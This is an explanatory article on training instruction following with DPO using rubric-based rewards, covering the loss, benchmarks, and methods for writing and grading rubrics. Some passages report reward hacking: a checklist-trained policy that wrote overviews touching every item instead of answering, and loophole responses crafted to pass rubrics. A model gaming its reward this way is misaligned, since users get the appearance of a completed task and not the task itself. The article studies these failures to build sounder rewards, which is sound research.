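# Rubric-based rewards for training instruction following with direct preference optimisation

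## Instruction following, reward models and direct preference optimisation

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce a response that meets all of a user's requirements, including topic, content, length, format and tone. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good responses, then train it further with a reward, a signal that marks some of the model's own responses as better than others. A rubric-based reward comes from grading each response against a list of criteria specific to the instruction. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one way to train a model using those grades. It uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected".

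Ordinary requests mix requirements that a simple program can check with requirements that it can't, and a reward for instruction following has to cover both. In one example from *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten different customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number, and then for a two-sentence summary of the overall sentiment and key points. *InFoBench* breaks this request into eight yes/no questions, and a fluent, plausible set of reviews fails one of them if a single review is two sentences long. A short program can check the "CUSTOMER" prefix, but no simple program can check whether the summary captures the key points.

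### Scalar reward models, AI judges and rubrics

Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. Given an instruction $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, and training shifts probability towards responses with a high reward. The raw data are usually comparisons, because people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an excellent one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO.

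The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects comparisons to scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. A scalar reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it to a set of comparisons by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one. The network can then score responses that nobody has compared.

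A scalar reward model gives each response a single number, which doesn't show why one response beat another, and these models often score long, detailed responses above ones that do what the user asked. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) measured this with 444 pairs in which one response meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. On the pairs where the worse response broke exactly one constraint, the scalar reward model ArmoRM picked the better response 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

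An AI judge is a language model prompted to evaluate responses, either one at a time (pointwise judging) or by picking the better of two (pairwise judging). It needs no comparison data. A holistic judge gives one overall score without a rubric for the instruction, so it chooses what to weigh anew each time, and that choice is not visible. Such a judge is not obviously an improvement for this purpose, since GPT-4o got 54.4% on the same subset of pairs.

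A rubric separates the choice of criteria from the grading. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A criterion can be a hard rule that is either met or not ("exactly ten reviews"), or a principle that can be met to some degree ("the summary reads naturally"). A rubric with only yes/no questions is a checklist. Typically one language model, the rubric generator, writes the criteria, and a judge grades the response on each of them. Verifier programs can replace the judge on criteria that code can check exactly. The grades are then averaged or combined by some other formula, so a rubric reward, too, usually ends up as a single number, but anyone can trace that number back to particular criteria.

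Written rules were used in reward training before instruction-specific rubrics were. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a dialogue model, Sparrow, on 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." Human raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and recorded whether it did. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these verdicts and used it in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published the same year, used an AI model to apply a fixed set of written principles. In 2024, Cook and colleagues prompted a language model to extract a checklist from each instruction for use in evaluation. Instruction-specific criteria became training rewards in 2025, in work by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*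 by Viswanathan and colleagues.

### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers who had a scalar reward model would normally use it in a reinforcement learning loop. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, an algorithm adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats many times. The aim of the loop is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

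The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

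Rafailov and colleagues showed how to pursue the same objective without the loop. Their starting point is that the best policy for this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response and scale it up or down according to the reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation also works in reverse, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

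$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same instruction, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. Substituting what remains into the loss for a scalar reward model gives the DPO loss. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $s_\theta(y)$ is how much more probable, on a logarithmic scale, a response is under the policy than under the reference model:

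$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This expression is easy to compute. For each pair, training computes the probability of two existing responses under two models, then adjusts the policy's weights as in any classification problem. It requires no new responses from the policy and no separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the policy still orders wrongly.

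A small $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference model. At the start of training the two are identical, so $s_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for any $\beta$. Now suppose training raises the quantity inside $\sigma$ to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have to grow to about 7 times the reference model's odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, they have to grow to about 22,000 times. Factors of that size are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a whole response is a product over perhaps hundreds of words. The learning rate and the number of passes over the data also affect how far the policy moves, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens and never reaches zero.

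### Where the reward enters

The DPO loss contains no external reward, so a rubric affects the trained policy only by determining which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$. Viswanathan and colleagues, for instance, sample two responses to each instruction, grade both against a checklist, and label the higher-scoring one as chosen. The loss does not include the size of the gap, so it treats two answers to the hotel request that score 95 and 40 the same way as two that score 71 and 70. A developer can, however, use the scores to discard near-ties before training.

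This makes DPO convenient for comparing rewards. A researcher can replace a rubric with a scalar reward model or a holistic judge, relabel the same responses, and change nothing else. It also limits how much a better reward can help. Two rewards that order every pair the same way produce the same labels, however different their scores, so a rubric can help only by ordering some pairs differently or by changing which pairs the developer keeps. Any other part of a reported gain must come from the training procedure, meaning the prompts, the sampling, the rules for selecting pairs, the loss and its settings, and the number of rounds.

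### Offline, iterative and online training

The procedure just described is called offline training because the developer collects and labels all the pairs once, then trains on that fixed set. It takes little compute, since the judge has to grade each response only once. But the policy changes during training, so the pairs may eventually show mistakes it no longer makes and miss the ones it has started to make.

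Iterative DPO refreshes the data between rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each round samples several responses per instruction from the latest policy and pairs the highest-scoring response, as chosen, with the lowest-scoring, as rejected. Another run of DPO then starts from the latest policy and also uses it as the new reference model. Because the reference model is updated, the penalty applies only to movement since the previous round, so the policy can move further in total. The labels can come from a scalar reward model or an AI judge, but Chen and colleagues took them from the policy itself, using the ratio $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the previous round as the score, with a penalty on length. They also mixed in some of the preference pairs from the policy's first run of DPO. With no new outside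 feedback, their two models gained about 8 and 9 percentage points on AlpacaEval, one of the benchmarks described below. Extra rounds can therefore bring large gains even without a better source of labels, so when a paper introduces a new reward and a new procedure together, some of the improvement may come from the procedure.

In online training, the policy keeps writing new responses, and the reward scores them immediately. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 responses per prompt, checked them with verifier programs, and used a reward that adds up the constraints each response meets. The size of each score affects training, whereas a DPO pair would record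 only that a response meeting four of five constraints ranks above one meeting three. The same rubric can therefore give the policy more information online than offline. However, grading has to continue throughout training, which takes little compute with short programs but can take a lot with a large AI judge and a long rubric.

### How the benchmarks compute their scores

The instruction-following benchmarks differ in who does the checking and in how much credit a partial success earns.

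*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, which scores responses entirely with code. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of checkable instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words". The prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which a response follows every such instruction, and the instruction-level score is the share of individual instructions followed. Each score has a strict version, which checks the response as it stands, and a loose version. Loose scoring also checks copies of the response without the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, and accepts the response if any version passes. This prevents an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also wrongly pass a response that meets a word limit only after a line is removed. The same GPT-4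 responses scored 76.9% on the strict prompt-level measure and 85.4% on the loose instruction-level one.

*MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses code to score responses, on 1,200 test prompts split equally among four difficulty levels. Level I prompts contain one category of constraint and Level IV prompts contain four. The overall score matches the unweighted average of accuracy across the levels. Across the 18 models in the original study, average accuracy fell from 80.8% at Level I to 36.8% at Level IV.

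InFoBench, the source of the hotel request, has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. GPT-4 answers the questions for each response, and the score is the share of all questions answered "yes". Instructions with more questions therefore count more, and the harder half of the benchmark supplies 69% of the questions.

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from simple instructions and adds one constraint at each level, up to five, for a total of 820 instructions. Programs check the closed-ended tasks and an AI judge checks the open-ended ones. The hard satisfaction rate is the share of instructions at a given level for which the response meets every constraint, so a response that meets four out of five counts as zero. The soft satisfaction rate would count it as 0.8. Scores from different judges aren't safely comparable, and Jiang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4,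 while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports FollowBench results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure the general quality of responses to open-ended requests that have no list of constraints. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts selected from real users' requests. An AI judge compares each response with a fixed baseline model's response twice, with the order swapped the second time, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the verdicts gives a win rate. AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, and reports the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's response to the baseline's.

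Length badly distorts AlpacaEval's raw win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. To estimate a length-controlled win rate, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set that difference to zero. This narrowed the baseline's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

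Two unrelated benchmarks share the name IFBench. The one by Peng and colleagues is the set of 444 response pairs described earlier. It scores a reward by how often it picks the response that meets all the constraints. The one by Pyatkin and colleagues tests policies on 300 prompts, using 58 types of code-checked constraint that are not in IFEval. They built it because they found that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. In mid-2025, models with high IFEval scores, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still scored below 50% on it.

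## How the rubrics are written

A rubric generator can work from the instruction alone or from the instruction and some responses to it. This choice affects which criteria the rubric includes, and researchers disagree about which approach is better.

### Prompting from the instruction alone

The simplest method is to prompt a language model to turn the instruction into a checklist. Cook and colleagues built their checklists this way, and *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* calls it the direct method. It takes one model call per instruction, and the same checklist applies to every response to that instruction.

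A direct checklist may only repeat the instruction item by item and leave out whatever the user didn't spell out. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the capital of France in which the generated rubric checked only that the response named Paris, so a response that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. Training on that reward would not discourage the error. Vague criteria have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, a loosely worded criterion about the definition of convergence let a wrong definition pass.

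### Listing the ways sampled responses fail

Viswanathan and colleagues proposed a candidate-based method, which defines a requirement as anything whose absence makes a response fail. For each instruction, they sampled several responses of uneven quality from four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then used the instruction and responses to write a checklist of questions covering all the ways the responses could fail, and gave each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. The researchers applied this method to 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

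One WildChat user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The resulting checklist scores the text on whether it explains the effect (weight 100), flows logically (90), covers several ways dyspraxia matters (80), avoids irrelevant information (75) and is concise (75). Only the first criterion restates the request, and the other four are the kind one would think of after reading some weak answers.

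To compare the two methods, the researchers generated both kinds of checklist for all 500 InFoBench instructions. GPT-4o rated the checklists without knowing which method had produced each one, and the researchers themselves rated those for 50 of the easier instructions. "Natural" here means that the questions follow from the instruction, and "atomic" means that each question covers a single point.

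| Rating (%) | Researchers: direct | Researchers: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |

Both the researchers and GPT-4o preferred the candidate-based checklists overall. The researchers rated only 50 instructions and preferred these checklists 28 to 19, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o preferred them 256 to 203, which is less likely to be chance. On comprehensiveness, the researchers rated the candidate-based checklists 8 points higher, while GPT-4o rated them about 4 points lower. So these ratings don't settle whether showing responses to the generator makes a checklist more complete.

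In the more important test, the researchers labelled preference pairs with each kind of checklist, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO, and compared the trained models.

| Model | IFEval, mean of four scores | IFEval, strict prompt-level | InFoBench | FollowBench, soft | FollowBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct checklists | 75.8 | 69.5 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
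| Candidate-based checklists | 78.6 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

The paper reports a mean IFEval score of 76.9 for direct checklists, but the four scores in that row (74.3, 69.5, 81.5 and 77.9) average 75.8. With the corrected mean, the model trained on direct checklists scores 1.5 points lower than before training, rather than 0.4, and 2.8 points lower than the model trained on candidate-based checklists, rather than 1.7.

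Direct and candidate-based checklists both raise the InFoBench score by about 6 points. That makes sense, because InFoBench's own questions closely resemble a direct checklist. Candidate-based checklists do better on FollowBench and IFEval. On IFEval's strict prompt-level measure, however, they leave the model's score unchanged, while direct checklists lower it by 3 points. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that small IFEval differences are probably noise.

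They suggest that the advantage may arise because candidate-based checklists are more detailed and objective, or because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, had little left to learn from a checklist that restates the instruction. The importance weights could also matter, since the paper describes them only for the candidate-based method.

In early experiments, training with checklist rewards sometimes produced a policy that wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist, which may be why it scored well. The researchers then added the same "universal" criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. It covers whether the response addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and whether its tone suits the context.

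The universal criterion is a fixed, general principle of the kind that instruction-specific rubrics were meant to replace, and it has the most influence when the checklist is short. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the generated checklist has two questions, with weights of 100 and 75, so the universal criterion makes up 36% of the total weight. For the dyspraxia question, it makes up 19%.

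### Contrasting preferred and rejected responses

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, start from preference data. The input is an instruction with two or more responses, ranked from best to worst. A prompt takes the generator, GPT-4.1 mini, through three steps:

1. Turn every explicit requirement in the instruction into a hard rule.
2. List the specific reasons why the better responses beat the worse ones.
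3. Rewrite each reason as a general principle that would apply in any domain.

Under the prompt's rules, a principle is invalid if it still mentions a particular fact, name or topic. For instance, the generator may note in step 2 that the preferred response correctly called Zeus a myth, but the rubric can't mention Zeus. The output is a numbered list of hard rules and principles.

The rewriting step keeps details of the preferred answer out of the rubric, but it also tends to make the principles general enough to suit almost any instruction. In one example, the prompt is to create a vivid, unique character in fewer than two paragraphs. Its rubric has three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as keeping a consistent tone and avoiding unnecessary elaboration.

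A filter then removes unreliable rubrics. A judge receives the rubric and a pair of responses and predicts which one the preference data label as better. If there are only two responses, the filter keeps the rubric only if the prediction is right. For a longer ranked list, the judge must predict at least half of the pairwise labels correctly, and only the correctly predicted pairs stay in the dataset. Guessing would get half right on average, so the filter is weak for longer lists. It also doesn't test whether the rubric made any difference, because a useless rubric will pass if the judge would have picked the right response without it.

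The rubrics also depend on the quality of the preference labels. For the instruction-following data, verifier programs decide which response is preferred. For the science and medical data, two existing reward models rank the responses, so those rubrics partly describe what reward models already score highly. Finally, Liu and colleagues train a smaller generator on the surviving rubrics. It receives only the instruction, so responses are needed to build its training data but not to use it.

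### Whether the generator should see responses

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object to deriving criteria from observed responses, because comparing responses reveals only what differs between them. The comparison misses any requirement that all the responses meet or all of them break. For example, if every sampled answer to the hotel request contains exactly ten reviews, a rubric based on the differences between those answers could omit the number of reviews, and a later response with nine would not be penalised. Liu and Wang add that a generator trained on such rubrics may inherit the same gaps, even if it is never given a response.

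The objection is strongest for expectations the user leaves unstated. The OpenRubrics prompt takes explicit requirements from the instruction, so the number of reviews should still appear as a hard rule. The candidate-based method is also less vulnerable than a pure comparison, because its generator looks for failures and can identify one that every response shares.

Seeing a response also seems to help. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models write rubrics with and without a sample response in the prompt, then measured how often the rubrics picked the better response on three benchmarks. The sample, which came from the same model and carried no label, improved accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by 3 to 13 points. The reason isn't clear, but some of the scores without a sample were far below the 50% that guessing would give on pairs, which suggests that ties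 counted as errors. A sample may therefore help mainly by making the criteria specific enough to separate two responses.

Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, generates flawed responses to improve its rubrics instead of relying on responses that are already available. One model writes a response that satisfies every criterion in the current rubric but still has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Averaged over nine sets of preference pairs, the finished rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in a single step.

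Both parts of the procedure seem necessary. Accuracy was 71.7% when the system looked for loopholes without writing responses, and 72.8% when it wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric. Deliberately flawed responses also partly address Liu and Wang's objection, since they can break requirements that ordinary responses all satisfy.

### Reasoning about the task

Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, published in October 2026, gives its generator only the instruction. The generator first reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding and which are optional, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. It then writes hard rules and principles. The prompt tells it to keep a criterion only if it passes five tests:

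- It follows from the instruction or the type of task.
- Substantively different good responses could satisfy it.
- It would still be useful for responses nobody has seen yet.
- It captures a meaningful success or failure.
- It doesn't duplicate another criterion.

To train this 4-billion-parameter generator, Liu and Wang had a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write the reasoning and rubrics for 41,388 labelled preference pairs. The larger model wrote each rubric without seeing the responses, then graded the two responses separately. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 cases in which the preferred response scored higher. The rubrics average 4.9 criteria, 56% of which are hard rules. The responses affect which rubrics are kept, though not how they are worded. About 5% of all cases were removed because the two responses tied, which can happen when both meet every requirement.

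Liu and Wang compared the generator's rubrics with those in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which experts wrote from the instructions alone. They used a model to decide whether each generated criterion meant the same as an expert one. Recall is the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers, precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert one, and F1 combines the two. The table gives results for 123 instruction-following prompts. Rubric-RM is the OpenRubrics system, and Rubric-ARM is a related system that trains the generator and judge together.

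| Generator | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

ReVeR's rubrics come closest to the experts'. Most of its lead is in precision, meaning that it writes fewer criteria that the experts didn't write. This only partly fits the objection. If contrasting responses mainly caused a generator to miss requirements, Rubric-RM should have much lower recall than ReVeR, but it is only 3.4 points behind. The systems also differ in their underlying models and in the models that wrote their training data, and ReVeR's prompt contains examples from RubricBench. Liu and Wang excluded those examples from the test, but they may still have taught the generator the benchmark's style.

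The last row is better evidence, because it compares the same generator before and after one change. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's generator further with GRPO. A rubric earned a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored strictly higher under it, and 0 otherwise. F1 fell from 46.3 to 38.1, and the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%, with the number of criteria almost unchanged. Many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish or in capital letters, and the new ones tended to name general qualities such as accuracy.

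The reward explains this shift. When two responses pass the same number of hard rules, only a graded principle can separate them, and a tie earns nothing. Although the generator still never saw a response, rewarding rubrics that distinguish responses was enough to make it write fewer requirements that both responses often meet. Accuracy on the same prompts improved only slightly, with ReVeR picking the preferred response 61.0% of the time before this training and 62.1% after. When principles decided the outcome, it was right less than half the time, compared with about 76% when hard rules did.

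Some of the fall in F1 may be due to strict matching. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts wanted a clear step-by-step structure. The retrained generator wrote that the response should be clear and organised enough to follow without specialist knowledge, and the matching model didn't count this as equivalent.

### Human-written and generated rubrics

RubricBench also measures how much better a judge does with a human-written rubric than with one it wrote itself. Its 1,147 response pairs were chosen to be difficult, often because the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Two annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists.

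DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better response 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with its own rubric and 84.9% with the human one. The 27-point gap between generated and human rubrics is the paper's headline figure. Across the seven models tested, the gap ranges from 22 to 28 points. Most models gained far less than DeepSeek-V3.2 from their own rubrics, typically around 3 points.

Sampling more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o mini's score, which was 48.0% with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human-written criteria per instruction, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubrics.

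The gap is much smaller for instruction following. With the OpenRubrics prompts, human rubrics raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the instruction-following pairs from 62.9% to 71.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 74.2% to 85.5%. On safety, where the human rubrics spell out when to refuse, the same two models rose from about 30% or less to over 90%. The instruction-following figures are rough because that subset has little more than a hundred pairs. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and current ones may write better rubrics.

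Zhang and colleagues also compared generated criteria with human-written ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. They call the second figure a hallucination rate, which is too harsh because it includes sensible criteria that the annotators left out.

The worst errors come from rubrics that ignore a flaw in the request. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human experts' rubric rewards a response that notices the omission and asks for the rate. The generated rubric instead checks the arithmetic under whatever rate the response assumes, so the judge preferred a response that made up a rate of 3%. When Liu and Wang tried ReVeR on the same instruction, it produced a more lenient rubric than the experts', accepting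 either a request for the missing rate or a clearly stated assumption. It still led to the right verdict, partly because the response that assumed 3% contained an arithmetic mistake.

Fu and colleagues found the same weakness in a rubric written from a single prompt for a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. It gave the most weight to listing every company. They instead prompt the model in five roles, including user, domain expert and educator, and pool the criteria. The pooled rubric rewards stating that the task is impractical. With GPT-OSS-120B, the method raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 64.4% to 74.5%.

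A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) sampled five rubrics for each of a set of difficult response pairs and had GPT-5 rate them. They then tested two judges with 8 billion parameters on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor rubric. The judge based on Qwen3 was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. For the judge based on Tulu 3, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference to either judge's accuracy.

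These numbers somewhat overstate the effect of rubric quality. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, so the good rubrics were bound to favour the preferred response more often. The harm from poor rubrics still matters for DPO, because a wrong verdict trains the policy towards the worse response.

Kawabata and Sugawara's system, C2, addresses bad rubrics by training both the rubric generator and the judge. For each pair of responses, they sampled 16 rubrics and measured how far each one moved a judge towards or away from the correct label. They then used DPO to train the generator to prefer the most helpful rubric over the most misleading one. They also trained the judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful and, if it isn't, to judge again without it. When the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from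 76% to 70% for the Qwen3 version of C2, and from 73% to 52% for a judge that couldn't reject rubrics. Rejecting bad rubrics helped somewhat more than writing better ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, the Qwen3 version lost 2.3 points without the trained judge and 1.5 points without the trained generator.

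## How a response is scored against a rubric

A pointwise judge grades a response on each criterion, and a formula combines the grades into a score. A pairwise judge compares two responses using the rubric and picks the better one. In DPO, a grading error or a different formula affects training only if it changes the preference labels or the choice of pairs.

### Grading each criterion separately

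In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, the judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also wrote the checklists. It grades each response on each criterion from 0 to 100. The judge samples its answers at random, so its score for the same response and criterion can vary. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore average 25 scores per criterion. If the scores vary independently, the random error of the mean is a fifth of that of a single score. Averaging can't fix systematic mistakes, such as consistently misjudging the length of a text.

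Language models are bad at checking some simple properties, such as whether a letter appears at least three times. For these, a model also writes a verifier program, but only if it is highly confident that code can check the requirement exactly. The program gives 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the criterion's score is the average of the program's result and the judge's mean score. If there is no program, the criterion's score is just the judge's mean score.

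Averaging the judge's score with the program's score reduces the effect of an error in either one, but it also lets an error in one distort a correct score from the other. For example, if a response exceeds a word limit, and the program correctly gives it 0 but the judge wrongly gives it 90, the criterion scores 45 out of 100 even though the response failed it.

The programs make mistakes. An earlier system, AutoIF, used test cases to remove bad programs, but Viswanathan and colleagues don't. In one of their examples, a user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" One response is correct, and the other starts in mangled Spanish and breaks down into fragments of several languages. The program gave both responses 100. The checklist judge gave them 95.2 and 0, so the combined score still ranks them correctly. A holistic judge using the same model gave both 100.

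Some score differences are too small to mean much. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist judge gave two acceptable sentences 97.3 and 96.6, and both passed the program. The scalar reward model Skywork gave the same sentences 33.1 and 8.0. The checklist scores are more sensible, but a pair this close is worth discarding before training.

The researchers trained policies with either the judge or the programs removed to find out how much each contributes. The table shows the share of FollowBench instructions for which a response met every constraint. Content constraints narrow what an open-ended answer should cover.

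| Scoring method | All constraints | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Programs only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 59.2 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Judge and programs | 75.3 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

The combination has the best average, but the programs didn't help where expected. Code should help most with format, yet the policy did better on format without the programs. Adding them helped most with content, which code can rarely check. When training started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, the programs lowered the same FollowBench average from 55.3% to 51.7%. The argument for using verifier programs is good, but these experiments are weak evidence that adding them in this way improves the policy.

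### The cost of judging

Grading the responses takes far more compute than training on the resulting pairs. On eight H100 GPUs, Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours to grade the responses with 25 samples per criterion and about 3 hours to train each model. Grading took 72 hours with 10 samples, 40 with 5 and 32 with 3. The time doesn't fall in proportion to the number of samples, probably because the judge has to process the instruction and response however many scores it produces.

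Averaging fewer than 25 sampled scores worked about equally well on IFEval and InFoBench, but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench, with significant losses on content constraints and on constraints that describe a situation. A mean of 5 scores has about 2.2 times the random error of a mean of 25, which can reverse the order of two responses when their true scores are close. The researchers suggest that a noisy score is usually enough, but that difficult, ambiguous constraints need a more stable one. For a developer with limited compute, 5 samples looks like a reasonable compromise.

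Using a smaller judge also saves compute. The OpenRubrics system, Rubric-RM, uses one 8-billion-parameter model to write the rubric and another to compare the responses. Liu and colleagues timed it at 131 seconds for 100 prompts, compared with 203 seconds for RRM-7B, which reasons at length without a rubric, and 26 seconds for JudgeLRM-7B, which also uses no rubric. Developers can reduce Rubric-RM's compute by storing each rubric and reusing it for every response to the same instruction.

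### Comparing two responses directly

Rubric-RM's judge is pairwise. It receives the instruction, the rubric and both responses, and its prompt has three phases:

1. Choose a "gatekeeper" criterion, meaning the most important criterion that the judge can check without forming an opinion. Word limits, required formats and forbidden content qualify, but creativity and clarity don't.
2. Go through the rubric and assess both responses on every criterion, citing evidence.
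3. Name the winner and justify the choice.

The prompt mentions "simple rules" for deciding the winner but doesn't list any. The judge therefore has to decide how much weight to give the gatekeeper relative to everything else, and developers have no formula to inspect or change.

The gatekeeper directs attention to requirements that judges often overlook. Of the two responses to the request for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, one was a single paragraph and the other ran over the limit. RRM-7B and JudgeLRM preferred the longer response, citing its detail or vividness. Rubric-RM's judge used the paragraph limit as the gatekeeper and picked the single-paragraph response.

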